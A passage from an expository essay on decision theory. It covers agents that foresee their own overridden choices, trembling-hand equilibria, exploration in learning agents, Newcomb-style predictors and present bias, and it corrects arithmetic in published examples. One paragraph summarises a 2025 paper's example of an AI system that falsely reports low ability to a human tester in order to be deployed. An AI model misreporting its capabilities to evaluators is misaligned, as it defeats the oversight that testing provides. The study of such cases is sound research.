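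This result holds only if the override is unrelated to the circumstances that make an act good or bad. Suppose pitching out gains 10 if the runner is about to steal and loses 8 if he isn't, and Bob thinks these are equally likely. Without an override, pitching out is worth 1 on average, so he should do it. But suppose that when the runner is about to steal, and only then, pressure makes Bob pitch out with probability 0.6, whatever he decides. If he decides against pitching out, he will still do so in 60 per cent of the cases where it helps and none where it hurts. That is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3 on average, so he should decide against it. In general, he should weight each circumstance by the probability that it occurs and no override happens. A network can represent this case because a Mod node may depend on other events.

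Other players' responses can matter even if the override is unrelated to the circumstances. In matching pennies, the matcher who sometimes shows heads out of habit can correct for this when she deliberates. To show heads half the time overall, she needs to choose them with a probability p for which q + (1 − q)p = ½, so

p = (1 − 2q) / (2(1 − q))

Let the winner of each round gain 1 and the loser lose 1.

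| Override probability | Heads when she deliberates | Heads overall | Value of the game to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2/7 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

When q is at most 0.5, the habit doesn't lower her expected payoff under optimal play. When q is higher, she can't fully offset the habit even by always choosing tails when she deliberates. Her opponent always shows tails, so she wins only when she deliberates, and her expected payoff is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.

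She can correct for her habit only because her opponent can't tell when she is acting on it. If he could, he would win every round in which she acted on it and break even in the rest, so with a q of 0.3 she would lose an average of 0.3 per round. A false reputation for a habit is also useful to her. If he believes that she shows heads automatically with probability 0.7, he will always show tails. If she in fact always deliberates and knows what he believes, she can show tails too and win every round. A network can describe this case because each agent has its own Mod node for her decision.

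### A company that foresees its own bias

If another procedure overrides an agent's later decision, the agent's best earlier decision can change. Gal and Pfeffer illustrate this with a toothpaste company that has to decide whether to advertise and then whether to increase its supply. Sales will be high with probability 0.5 if it doesn't advertise and 0.7 if it does. But advertising will make the executives overconfident, and they will decide about supply believing that the probability of high sales is 0.9.

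The network has a main block with the true probabilities and a "bias" block with the inflated probability. An arrow runs from the advertising decision to the Mod node for the supply decision, because the company is biased only if it advertises. The executives aren't biased yet, so they can take their future bias into account. Gal and Pfeffer conclude that an unbiased company would advertise, while a company that foresees its bias should neither advertise nor increase supply.

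The printed payoffs don't lead to this result. If the company advertises and increases supply, it makes 70 with high sales and loses 70 with low sales. If it advertises and holds supply steady, it makes 50 or loses 40. With the true probability of high sales at 0.7, increasing supply has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 70 − 0.3 × 70 = 28, and holding it steady has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 40 = 23. An unbiased company would also increase supply after advertising, so the bias does no harm and the company should advertise anyway.

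The right-hand column below corrects the example by replacing the loss of 70 with a loss of 150. Gal and Pfeffer do not make this correction. Any loss between about 114 and 220 would have the effect they describe.

| Plan | Expected profit, printed payoffs | Expected profit, loss changed to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise, increase supply | 28 | 4 |
| Advertise, hold supply | 23 | 23 |
| Don't advertise, increase supply | 10 | 10 |
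| Don't advertise, hold supply | 15 | 15 |

An unbiased company now advertises, holds supply steady and expects 23. Biased executives would value increasing supply at 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 150 = 48 and holding it steady at 41, so they would increase it. Advertising and then increasing supply is actually worth only 4. A company that foresees this expects 4 if it advertises and 15 if it doesn't, so it shouldn't advertise.

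In the example, the bias is certain once the company has advertised, so the executives' unbiased judgement has no effect on what they do and, strictly speaking, their best response about supply is undetermined. If the bias takes over only with probability q, the best response is to hold supply steady, and advertising is worth 23(1 − q) + 4q = 23 − 19q. This is more than 15 if q is below 8/19 (about 0.42). A company that underestimates its bias, which economists call partial naivety, can make the wrong choice. If it thinks q is 0.3 when the bias is certain, it will advertise, expecting 17.3, when the true expected value is 4.

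The company can avoid its bias by not advertising, but Bob can't avoid the pressure on his second pitch, which will be the same whatever he does on the first. He can only reduce how much he loses if he gives in.

### Bob's two pitches

Suppose pitching out on the first pitch would gain Bob 5, ignoring its effect on the second pitch, and he will decide not to pitch out on the second. If he were certain to follow that decision, he should pitch out now. But pitching out now makes a second pitch out worth 20 less. If there is a 0.3 probability that another procedure will override his decision and pitch out, his expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6, which exceeds the gain of 5, so he should not pitch out now.

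Alice's response can change as well. Suppose that stealing on the second pitch gains her 4 if Bob doesn't pitch out and loses her 10 if he does. She would steal if she were sure that he wouldn't pitch out. With a 0.3 chance that he gives in and does, stealing is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2, so she shouldn't steal. Bob's weakness then protects him from a steal, and he would have to weigh that benefit against the harm it does him.

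Gal and Pfeffer report a full equilibrium for their version, and they also conclude that Bob is less likely to pitch out on the first pitch because he doubts himself on the second. Their figures need some care. They give Bob's best response on the second pitch as pitching out with probability 0.2 if Alice's team is leading and 0.52 if his own is. By their definition, his actually played strategy should be:

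- Alice's team leading: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44
- Bob's team leading: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.664

The printed figures are 0.58 and 0.71. A different override probability q wouldn't explain both, since 0.58 would require q = 0.475 and 0.71 would require q ≈ 0.40.

The best responses don't follow from the payoffs Gal and Pfeffer print for a single pitch. When Alice's team is leading, stealing is worth −26 to her if Bob pitches out and −4 if he doesn't, while not stealing is worth 10 and 0. Not stealing is also better for her in both cases when Bob's team is leading. She should therefore never steal deliberately, and Bob should never decide to pitch out against a manager who doesn't steal. The error may be in the printed table rather than the calculation. Either way, their conclusion about Bob rests on the reasoning about the 20 units, not on the reported probabilities.

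### Learning which procedure someone uses

Bob's 0.3 and the list of procedures that might take over are both assumptions of the example, but Gal and Pfeffer show how to learn such probabilities for an opponent. They built a player for repeated rock-paper-scissors that has several models of how its opponent decides. In the simplest model, the opponent follows a predictor, an algorithm that forecasts the next move from past moves. If the predictor forecasts rock, the player should choose paper. But an opponent who expects paper will choose scissors, and one who expects the player to counter scissors with rock will choose paper. The chain can stop there because the game has only three moves.

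After every round, the player revised its probabilities for these models and played its best response. Gal and Pfeffer tested the player in ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each of the top contestants from a programming competition, and it beat all of them. It used only the last four rounds of play, while its opponents could use the last hundred. One opponent was the competition's winner, Iocaine Powder, but without its strategy of returning to random play when losing. The experiment is good evidence that considering how an opponent decides helps a player. It didn't test whether an agent can learn its own override probability or benefit from knowing it.

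An agent would need different data for that, because it may not be able to infer q from its acts alone. A matcher who shows heads half the time may have no habit, or she may have a habit with q = 0.3 and be correcting for it perfectly. She would have to remember what she decided as well as what she did. She could then take the rounds in which she decided on tails and estimate q as the share in which she showed heads. Rounds in which she decided on heads don't help, because she would have shown heads with or without the habit.

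Researchers have gone further with learning about other agents. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, describe diagrams with a similar switch, which chooses among models of another agent. They criticise networks of influence diagrams for covering only single interactions. In their own diagrams, an agent acts repeatedly, observes what happens and updates its beliefs about the other agent's model, which may also change. The number of possible models grows exponentially over time, so Zeng and Doshi group models that predict the same behaviour. This doesn't affect the best plan, which depends only on what the other agent will do.

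The same shortcut would work for self-prediction. Bob needn't know whether he would pitch out from fear of blame or from respect for the experts, if he would do it in the same circumstances either way. But he must have thought of the behaviour. According to *Diversifying Agent's Behaviors in Interactive Decision Models* (2022), most research on these interactive diagrams still assumes that the other agent's true behaviour is among the models listed. Bob's network depends on a similar assumption about himself. A network with only two blocks for his decision can't represent the possibility that he might also panic and call for some other pitch.

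### Types in Bayesian games

Economists usually represent uncertainty about other players with a Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. Every player has a type, which contains all her private information, including what she wants and what she believes about the others. She knows her own type and assigns probabilities to the others' types. In equilibrium, each type plays a best response.

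A Bayesian game can reproduce the matcher's habit. With probability 0.3 she is a type who likes showing heads whether or not she wins, and with probability 0.7 she is an ordinary type. In equilibrium, the ordinary type shows heads with probability 2/7, as in the model with an override, so her opponent faces the same behaviour in both models.

The difference between the two models matters to the player. In the model with two types, the ordinary type knows that no habit will interfere, and the type who likes heads doesn't mind losing. Suppose q is 0.7 and the opponent always shows tails. The ordinary type also always shows tails, so she wins every time. In the model with an override, a single person wins 30 per cent of the time and loses the rest, so the game is worth −0.4 to her. Bob needs the override model on the first pitch, because he has to judge what he may do under pressure by what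 he wants now.

Standard game theory can also provide this, if a chance event between the decision and the act determines whether the override occurs. Gal and Pfeffer called their language strictly more expressive than Bayesian games in *Reasoning about rationality and beliefs* (2004), but in their fuller account they describe the two as equally expressive. They prove that every Bayesian game has an equivalent network of proportional size. The method they describe for converting a network to a Bayesian game can produce a game exponentially larger than the network.

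Networks therefore give a more compact and readable description. In poker, for example, a single type combines a player's cards with her opinion of how often her opponent bluffs. A network represents the cards as information and the opinion as a choice among blocks. It also shows whether two players act differently because they want different things or believe different things, which may be impossible to tell from a type.

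### Beliefs about beliefs

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) introduces a kind of influence diagram for players who disagree about which game they are playing. In its example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its abilities honestly, and will deploy it only if it does. The system gains from being deployed, but it wrongly believes that the human can't see its abilities and that the human is trying to screen out dangerous ones, so it always reports low ability. If its ability is high, the human sees that the report is false and doesn't deploy it.

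Under ordinary Nash equilibrium, anything the human might do within the system's picture of the test counts as a best response, even acting at random, because the human is certain that picture is wrong. The system could then be responding to behaviour that would make no sense for the human it believes it is facing. Foxabbott and colleagues avoid this by limiting the beliefs to a finite number of levels. They start at the lowest level, where an agent takes everyone else's behaviour as given, and find that agent's best response. They then treat that response as fixed at the level above, and repeat this until they reach the actual game.

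Foxabbott and colleagues also write that networks of influence diagrams assume a common prior, whereas Gal and Pfeffer say that they relax this assumption. The runner example supports Gal and Pfeffer. In one version, Bob is certain that the runner is slow and assigns probability 0.8 to Alice being certain that the runner is fast. Bob therefore assigns probability 0.8 to the runner being slow and Alice being certain that he is fast, but an Alice with that belief assigns it probability 0. No common prior can produce both probabilities unless it assigns probability 0 to Bob's actual state of mind.

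The newer diagrams have no equivalent of Bob's 0.3 probability. Foxabbott and colleagues require each agent to be certain of its own beliefs. An agent could meet that requirement and still doubt its own acts, but they assume that each agent carries out the policy it chooses, and they use their levels to model what agents believe about one another. Zeng and Doshi's switch applies only to other agents. Gal and Pfeffer's Mod node for one's own decision is unusual among these models.

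### Which procedure counts as the agent

Gal and Pfeffer call an agent irrational only relative to a block. In the main block of the toothpaste example, increasing supply after advertising is a mistake that the company expects to make. In the bias block, it is both the best response and what the company actually does, so the company is rational by that block's beliefs. The other procedure counts as an override only if someone chooses the main block as the standard, because the mathematics does not determine which block to use.

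Letting another procedure make one's decision isn't always irrational. Bob's experts may understand baseball better than he does, in which case giving in to them would improve his decision. The calculation would still work, since u(b) can be higher than u(a), but it would be strange to call the 0.3 a probability of irrational behaviour. Similarly, people sometimes have good reason to leave a decision to Gaifman's "partner", who makes some of a person's decisions by feeling or inclination.

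The pressure on Bob could even be part of what he wants, since he may value being able to blame the experts. Suppose that on the second pitch not pitching out is worth 10 to him and pitching out is worth 8, but that in 30 per cent of games the pressure is strong and protection from blame is worth another 3. In those games pitching out is worth 11, so he chooses it deliberately. He therefore pitches out as often as he would if he always decided against it but gave in with probability 0.3.

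The two Bobs behave differently once pitching out carries a penalty. If they have already pitched out on the first pitch, a second pitch out is worth 20 less. The Bob who wants protection from blame compares 11 − 20 = −9 with 10 and holds back. His first pitch out lowers his payoff by 1 in 30 per cent of games, or by 0.3 on average. The Bob with an override still pitches out in 30 per cent of games, and loses 6 on average. Observing whether the real Bob still pitches out when the penalty is large could therefore show which model fits him.

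## Accidental and exploratory actions

Bob, the baseball manager, gives himself an override probability of 0.3 as an estimate of a real weakness. Other theories use override probabilities close to zero, for purposes that have little to do with how often anyone slips. Game theorists use them to separate reasonable equilibria from unreasonable ones, and designers of learning agents use them to assign a value to acts that the agent would otherwise never take.

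### Selten's trembling hand

In the following game, both players get 1 if they play Top and Left, and nothing otherwise.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) are both Nash equilibria, because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But the second is fragile, because the row player loses nothing by switching to Top and gains if her opponent happens to play Left.

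*Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) proposed a test that rules out such equilibria. It assumes that any player's hand may tremble, so every action has a small probability of being played by mistake. If the column player intends Right but plays Left by mistake with probability 0.01, Top is worth 0.01 and Bottom is worth 0. Top is better for any probability of a mistake above zero. The same argument favours Left for the column player, so (Bottom, Right) fails the test. (Top, Left) passes, since a 0.01 chance of a mistake only lowers the value of Top from 1 to 0.99.

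*Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) sets out the formal version, in which a player suffers "momentary insanity" with probability ε whenever she has to move. An unspecified psychological mechanism then determines her move, giving every available act a positive probability. Her behaviour follows the formula for Gal and Pfeffer's actually played strategy, with ε in place of q. The players know about the mistakes and choose their intended strategies accordingly. Selten calls an equilibrium "perfect" if it is the limit of equilibria of these games with mistakes as ε shrinks to zero, and he proved that every finite game has at least one.

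Selten wanted to treat complete rationality as "a limiting case of incomplete rationality" (quoted in van Damme, 1991, *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*), although he didn't think that rational players make mistakes. His reason comes from games with several moves. Suppose a firm is considering entering a town where a chain store has a monopoly. If it stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 5. If it enters, the store can accept the competition, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm stays out because the store plans to fight. The plan doesn't reduce the store's payoff, since the store never has to carry it out.

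The flaw in this plan appears only when we ask what the store would do if the firm entered, which never happens in this equilibrium. Trembles give entry a positive probability, so the question is no longer hypothetical. If the firm enters by mistake with probability ε, planning to fight lowers the store's expected payoff by 2ε compared with planning to accept. The store should therefore plan to accept, and the firm should then enter on purpose.

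### Which mistakes are likely

The unspecified mechanism can affect the result even when ε is close to zero. For example, the first game could include a third option, Wreck. A player who takes it loses 20, so nobody would choose it deliberately. If one player wrecks, the other loses 9 by playing Top or Left, and 7 by playing Bottom or Right. If the column player intends Right but plays Left by mistake with probability 0.01 and Wreck with probability 0.01, then Top is worth 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08 to the row player and Bottom is worth −0.07. Bottom remains better as both probabilities shrink in proportion, so (Bottom, Right) now passes Selten's test.

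Roger Myerson thought that an option nobody would choose shouldn't make such a difference. He assumed that players take more care to avoid mistakes that lower their payoff more, so those mistakes are much rarer. Here, playing Left by mistake barely reduces the column player's payoff, while playing Wreck reduces it by 20. Once Wreck is less than half as likely as Left, Top is again better than Bottom. Myerson's "proper" equilibria therefore exclude (Bottom, Right).

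His assumption is plausible for slips that effort can prevent, but less so for habits or pressure, which can be strongest where they do the most harm. An agent that expects habit or pressure to override its choice needs some idea of what it would do instead and how often this would happen.

### Allowing for one's own slips

In Selten's theory, players also allow for their own future mistakes. Suppose a player can make the last move herself or leave it to a partner, and whoever moves chooses whether both players get a payoff of 1 or 0. If she would slip with probability 0.02 and her partner with probability 0.01, keeping the move is worth 0.98 to her and handing it over is worth 0.99. Handing it over passes Selten's test because her probability of slipping can stay twice her partner's as both shrink to zero.

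Many theorists dislike this result. If she could count on herself, keeping the move and choosing well would guarantee her 1, and no other strategy would do better, whatever her partner did. In 1984 van Damme proposed "quasi-perfect" equilibria, in which players allow for others' mistakes but not for their own later ones, so she keeps the move. Jean-François Mertens considered this concept far superior to Selten's.

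Blume and Meier (2019) show in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that a player who ignores her own slips may also take a needless risk. Suppose a player with no opponents can take 1 now, or wait and then choose between 1 and 0. If she ignores her own slips, waiting seems just as good, but she might then choose 0 by mistake. In their solution, each player allows for her own slips but treats them as infinitely less likely than everyone else's combined. She then keeps the move in the first example and takes the 1 immediately in the second. They prove that every finite game in which players remember their earlier moves and information has an equilibrium of this kind.

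Their ranking suits a player who has no particular reason to doubt herself, but it would be wrong for Bob, who has evidence that his override probability is large. If he had a 0.3 chance of spoiling the last move and his partner had a 0.05 chance, he should let his partner make it, which raises his expected payoff from 0.7 to 0.95. The objection that keeping the move could guarantee him 1 assumes more control over his later act than he has. Selten's original treatment fits Bob better because it gives no player's slips a special status.

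### The chain store and the three levels of decision

In 1978 Selten extended the chain-store game to 20 towns, with a different firm considering entry in each. The firms decide one after another, after seeing what happened in the earlier towns. In the last town the store has no later firms to deter, so it should accept competition. The 19th firm can work this out and knows that a price war wouldn't deter the 20th, so it should enter too. By backward induction, every firm enters and the store accepts every time, which gives the store a total payoff of 40.

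A store known to fight in the first 17 towns could do much better. If the firms in those towns stay out and the last three enter, it earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten firms first enter to see whether it will fight, it earns 41. Selten found the backward induction argument logically sound but admitted that he would try deterrence if he had to play as the chain store.

Selten's trembles don't help here because they are independent of one another. A firm that has seen the store fight in ten towns must treat the fights as ten separate accidents and expect the store to accept competition in the next town. If each tremble has a probability of 0.01, the chance of ten in a row is 10⁻²⁰, so almost anyone would look for another explanation.

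Suppose instead that each firm thinks there is a 0.01 chance that the store's owner likes price wars and will always fight, and that any other owner fights only by mistake, with probability 0.01. After two price wars, the probability that this owner always fights is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.99

The next firm should stay out if it believes the owner enjoys price wars. This gives an ordinary owner a reason to fight early, so that later firms mistake him for one who enjoys it. The firms may anticipate this, which makes early price wars weaker evidence. But according to van Damme, models by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts show that a tiny initial doubt about whether the owner is ordinary is enough to deter entry while many towns remain. A small override probability therefore has very different effects depending on whether it applies separately to each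 move or just once to the player.

Selten looked for the explanation in how people make decisions. He proposed that they can reach a decision at three levels:

- **Routine.** The person does what has worked in similar situations, using crude and sometimes inadequate standards of similarity.
- **Imagination.** She pictures how each option might affect the course of events, much as a computer simulation would.
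- **Reasoning.** She makes a conscious effort to analyse the situation logically, with a simplified model whose assumptions come from her imagination.

In Selten's theory, the routine level always produces a decision. It also determines whether the person uses the other two levels, imagination and reasoning, each of which may produce a different decision. When the levels disagree, routine determines which decision the person follows. In the chain-store game, reasoning leads the owner to accept every entrant, while imagination leads the owner to fight the early ones. The owner may follow imagination without finding any flaw in the reasoning. Game theory describes only the reasoning level, so it does not cover how the owner chooses between the two.

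Like the Mod node in Gal and Pfeffer's networks, the routine level selects the procedure that determines the act. To predict her own behaviour, an owner has to predict which level her routine will choose, and she can't learn this by working out the best strategy more carefully. Selten's theory gives no probabilities for this choice, so it explains how someone can fail to act on an insight but doesn't predict how often this happens. It also doesn't treat such a failure as a mistake, since an owner who overrules her reasoning may end up with a payoff of 91 instead of 40.

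Robert Rosenthal responded to the paradox in 1981 by arguing that players should treat such games as one-person decision problems. At every move, they should assign probabilities to all later choices and work backwards. A firm that thinks the store will fight with probability f expects a payoff of 2(1 − f) from entering and 1 from staying out, so it should enter if f is below one half. The later choices include the player's own, so the store owner could assign a probability to overruling her reasoning in a later town, as Bob does for his second pitch. Rosenthal's approach does not assume equilibrium or mistakes whose probability shrinks to zero, but it leaves open where the probabilities come from.

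### Giving a value to acts that an agent never takes

An agent can also need a small override probability to evaluate its own options. Evidential expected utility uses probabilities conditional on an act, which are calculated by dividing by the probability that the agent takes that act. If the agent is certain that it won't take the act, that probability is zero and the act's expected utility is undefined. A program that must still return a number may return one unrelated to the facts.

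*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* illustrates this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. Its beliefs come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output. The probabilities are prices in a simulated market, where simple programs called traders bet against each other. Suppose one trader owns most of the money and bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The bet is conditional, so the market cancels it if the agent takes the $5. The prices make the $5 look better, so the agent takes it and the trader gets its stake back. This can happen every round, so the agent may never discover its mistake.

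Exploration solves this problem. The agent takes each act with a small probability, whatever its estimated value. It therefore sometimes takes the $10, and when it does, the trader loses money and the estimate improves. Eventually the agent takes the $10 except when it is exploring. Its behaviour follows the same formula as a trembling hand, but Selten's trembles are hypothetical, whereas an exploring agent actually takes the inferior act. If it explores in 1 per cent of rounds and picks either sum with equal probability, it takes the $5 about five times in 1,000 rounds. The loss is small here, but exploration could be disastrous if one of the options were to drive off a bridge.

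People estimate the results of many acts without trying them. A comment on *What would I do?*, an essay on self-prediction in simple algorithms, attributes this to our assumption that the world follows simple rules. A universe that rewards people for diving into a sewer is logically possible, and people who never tried it wouldn't find out. An agent without this assumption has to accept some real failures in order to learn.

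The agent's uncertainty about its choice, which Levi's weak thesis requires of anyone still deliberating, isn't enough to make the conditional value accurate. Any probability above zero makes the value defined, but the trader in the example loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10 from time to time.

### A predictor that knows less than the agent

Exploration can lead an agent astray when its payoff depends on a prediction. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses the agent's own beliefs from an earlier stage, when it had done less thinking. Let p be the probability that those earlier beliefs gave to the agent taking only the opaque box. The payoff is

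U = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 if the agent takes both boxes

The agent has had more time to compute than the predictor, so it can calculate p before it chooses. Suppose it has usually taken one box and explores in 2 per cent of rounds, picking either option with equal probability. The predictor can't foresee these exploratory choices. In the rounds where the agent takes both boxes by way of exploration, the predictor still expected one box, and p is as high as ever. The agent's estimates are therefore:

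- One box: 1,000,000p
- Both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes looks better by 1,000, so the agent starts doing so deliberately. The predictor adjusts its forecasts, and p falls. The agent still sees no reason to go back, because when it takes one box to explore, the predictor hasn't predicted that either, and the agent only loses the 1,000.

| What the agent does in 99 per cent of rounds | p | Average payoff |
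|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.99 | 990,010 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.01 | 10,990 |

The agent evaluates its options evidentially, but its two estimates have the same form as those of a causal decision theorist. Random exploration has removed the correlation between act and prediction that made taking one box look better in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist would approve of taking both boxes in each round. But someone choosing between the two rows of the table would pick the first, and the agent cannot tell from its estimates that this row exists.

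The same thing can happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Doug learns by exploration and Ed, who has similar powers of prediction, tries to match him. They start with normal effort and get 2 each. When Doug makes an extra effort at random, Ed doesn't predict it, so Doug gets 3. Doug learns to make an extra effort regularly, Ed learns to expect it, and they end up with 1 each.

*Two Major Obstacles* attributes the failure to the agent now having two ways of taking the same act. It can take one box because that seems best or because it is following the exploration rule, and others may find one easier to predict than the other. The agent learns from accidental acts only what happens when an act is unexpected. A much more powerful predictor that could foresee the exploration itself would remove the problem. It would predict one box whenever the agent was about to explore that option, so the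 agent would get about 1,000,000 when it explored taking one box and only 1,000 when it explored taking both.

Real overrides raise a similar difficulty. Suppose Bob judges how useful pitch outs are from the times when he gave in to pressure and ordered one. If Alice can see that the pressure is getting to him, she won't order a steal on those occasions, and his pitch outs will look pointless, even though they might work well when she didn't expect them.

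### Exploration that others can foresee

*Predictable Exploration* considers letting the agent explore in ways the predictor can foresee. For instance, a calculation that the predictor has time to finish could determine whether the agent explores and which option it tries. The agent would then learn from its exploratory rounds what happens when it predictably takes one box and when it predictably takes both.

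But the agent can do the calculation too. If it works out that it won't explore in this round and will take one box, its probability of taking both becomes zero, and the value of taking both is undefined again.

| Can the predictor foresee the exploration? | Can the agent? | Conditional values when the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Defined, but they differ only by the 1,000 |
| Yes | No | Defined, and they show the effect of being predicted |
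| Yes | Yes | Undefined for any act the agent knows it won't take |

The agent needs the second row. But if the predictor has the same information as the agent and less time to think, the agent can predict whatever the predictor can. Agents that reason by proof face a related problem, and the usual solution is a rule against proving which action they will take.

The agent can avoid this problem by using its beliefs from an even earlier stage, before it could tell whether it would explore. At that stage both options have positive probability, and the agent expects the predictor to foresee whichever one it takes. Taking one box is worth about 1,000,000 and taking both is worth about 1,000, so the agent takes one box. But this method ignores everything the agent has learned since.

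Choosing by its early beliefs can lower an agent's payoff. Suppose taking both boxes pays a bonus of 1,500,000 in half of all rounds, and only the agent finds out which rounds these are, shortly before it chooses. By its early beliefs, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 + 750,000 = 751,000 on average, so it always takes one box and gets 1,000,000. It would do better to take both boxes only in the bonus rounds. The predictor would then assign a probability of one half to the agent taking one box, and the average payoff would be 500,000 + 0.5 × 1,501,000 = 1,250,500.

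*Predictable Exploration* therefore suggests exploring policies instead of single acts. A policy is a rule that turns later information into an act, such as "take both boxes if there is a bonus". The agent chooses a policy based on its early beliefs, then applies it using its latest ones. It can still evaluate each policy by conditioning, because at the early stage it doesn't know which policy it will try.

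Policies also help in games, where predictable acts are often bad. In matching pennies, a player who explores only predictable acts learns that she loses with heads and loses with tails. She never finds out that a fifty-fifty mix would win half the time. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, predictable cooperation invites the other player to defect. The essay's example of a better policy is to cooperate with a slightly higher probability than one expects from the other player. Suppose Ed makes a normal effort with probability c, and Doug responds with c + 0.05. As long as this is no more than 1, Ed's expected payoff is

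2(c + 0.05) + 1 − c = 1.1 + c

Ed does better the more often he cooperates. If Doug tries this policy where Ed can see it, Ed should start cooperating, and Doug will learn that the policy benefits him.

But Ed must also realise that Doug's behaviour depends on Ed's own. If Ed learns by random exploration, his occasional extra efforts surprise Doug and look profitable, so Ed will defect anyway. A shrewder Ed might refuse to cooperate until Doug tried something more generous, training Doug to give away more.

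The agent also has to decide which stage of its beliefs to use when choosing a policy. The stage must be late enough for a sensible choice but early enough that the agent can't yet foresee its exploration. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* argues that a logical inductor probably has such a stage in the weaker-predictor problem, because it can learn to trust the predictor before it can reproduce the predictor's calculations. *Predictable Exploration* itself recommends deciding at the earliest stage where a sensible decision is possible, though it isn't clear what "sensible" should mean, as the essay acknowledges. At an early stage, the agent also can't consider every possible rule for using its later beliefs, so it would have to choose among policies that depend on a few key facts, and someone would have to pick those facts.

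## Predicting one's own choice at another time

An agent benefits from choosing a policy early only if it follows the policy later, and people often abandon their plans. Economists study this by treating one person as several players, or "selves", one for each date. Each self has its own preferences, controls only the choice on its own date, and has beliefs about what the later selves will choose. In the simplest of these models, a person abandons a plan because the later self wants something different from what the earlier self wanted, not because of a mistake or outside pressure.

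### Tastes that change with distance

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best plan for spending her wealth will still want to follow it later if everything turns out as she expected. He distinguished weighing a future pleasure by its date from weighing it by how far away it is. A person may care about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, which remains true as the date approaches. She may also care less about it because it is months away, but this matters less as the months pass.

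If she discounts pleasures by how far away they are, she will keep to her plans only if each extra year of delay reduces a pleasure's weight by the same proportion. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same to her in 1956 as in 1957, so in 1957 she still wants what she planned the year before. With any other pattern, her best plan will generally keep changing. If she doesn't notice this, she will typically be what Strotz calls a "spendthrift". If she does notice, she can precommit by removing options or arranging a penalty for herself, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him up. Or she can treat her later disobedience as a constraint and choose the best plan that she will actually follow, which she can find by backward induction, treating herself at each date as a different player.

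Many later models use a simpler pattern, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 to describe how generations care about one another. David Laibson later applied it to self-control. Leaving out ordinary impatience, a person's utility at any date is

U = utility now + β × (sum of all later utilities)

If β is 1, her preferences are consistent over time. If β is below 1, she has a present bias, meaning she gives extra weight to whichever date is the present.

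Suppose a task gives her a utility of −6 on the day she does it and 10 later, and her β is 0.5. The day before, both lie in the future, so she values the task at 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2 and wants to do it. On the day itself, only the benefit still lies in the future, so she values the task at −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 and refuses.

### Two ways of being partly wrong about oneself

How much she would pay the day before to commit herself depends on what she expects to do. Economists call her sophisticated if she knows what her β will be later and naive if she believes it will be 1. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) added the partially naive person, who knows she has a bias but underestimates it. She is certain that her later β will be β̂, a value between her true β and 1.

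In the example, she predicts that she will do the task if −6 + 10β̂ is above 0, that is, if β̂ is above 0.6. She then pays nothing for commitment because she sees no use for it. If her β̂ is below 0.6, she predicts that she will refuse, and commitment is worth the full 2 to her. A person who wrongly believes her β̂ is 0.55 therefore pays as much as someone who predicts herself correctly.

Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, describe partial naivety as a probability. Their agent believes that her tastes will stay the same with probability θ and change to a particular other set with probability 1 − θ. She is fully naive if θ is 1 and fully sophisticated if it is 0. In the example, she will do the task unaided only if her tastes don't change, so the probability t that she gives to doing it unaided equals θ. Leaving herself free is then worth 2t to her, so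 she will pay up to 2 − 2t for commitment.

*A "Dual Self" Representation for Stochastic Temptation* (Chatterjee and Krishna, 2009) presents a model with the same sum, in which an "alter ego" who appears at random may make the later choice. If the alter ego always refuses the task, its probability of appearing is an override probability, q = 1 − t. That probability may be accurate, whereas Eliaz and Spiegler's θ is a mistake whenever it is above 0, because they assume that the tastes will certainly change.

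| Earlier self's belief | Expected later choice | Most she will pay for commitment |
|---|---|---|
| β will be 0.5 (correct) | Refuse | 2 |
| β will be 0.55 | Refuse | 2 |
| β will be 0.65 | Do the task | 0 |
| β will be 1 | Do the task | 0 |
| She will do it with probability 0.75 | Uncertain | 0.5 |

Sudden drops like the one from 2 to 0 are a general feature of models in which the earlier self is certain about the later one. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, find it implausible that a tiny change in the later options matters so much to the earlier self. In their model, she is uncertain about what will tempt her and how strongly, which can make the change gradual. Chatterjee and Krishna's model, in which an alter ego appears with a fixed probability, is a special case.

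These two kinds of uncertainty can lead people to respond in opposite ways when a task becomes harder. Suppose one person thinks that her later β is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and another expects an alter ego to take over with probability 0.25. Both give themselves a 0.75 chance of doing the task, and both would pay up to 0.5 to commit to it. Now let the cost of the task rise from 6 to 7, so that committing to it is worth 1.5. The first person will do the task only if her β is above 0.7, which has a probability of one half, so the amount she would pay to commit rises to 0.75. The second person still has a 0.25 chance of failing, so the amount she would pay falls to 0.375.

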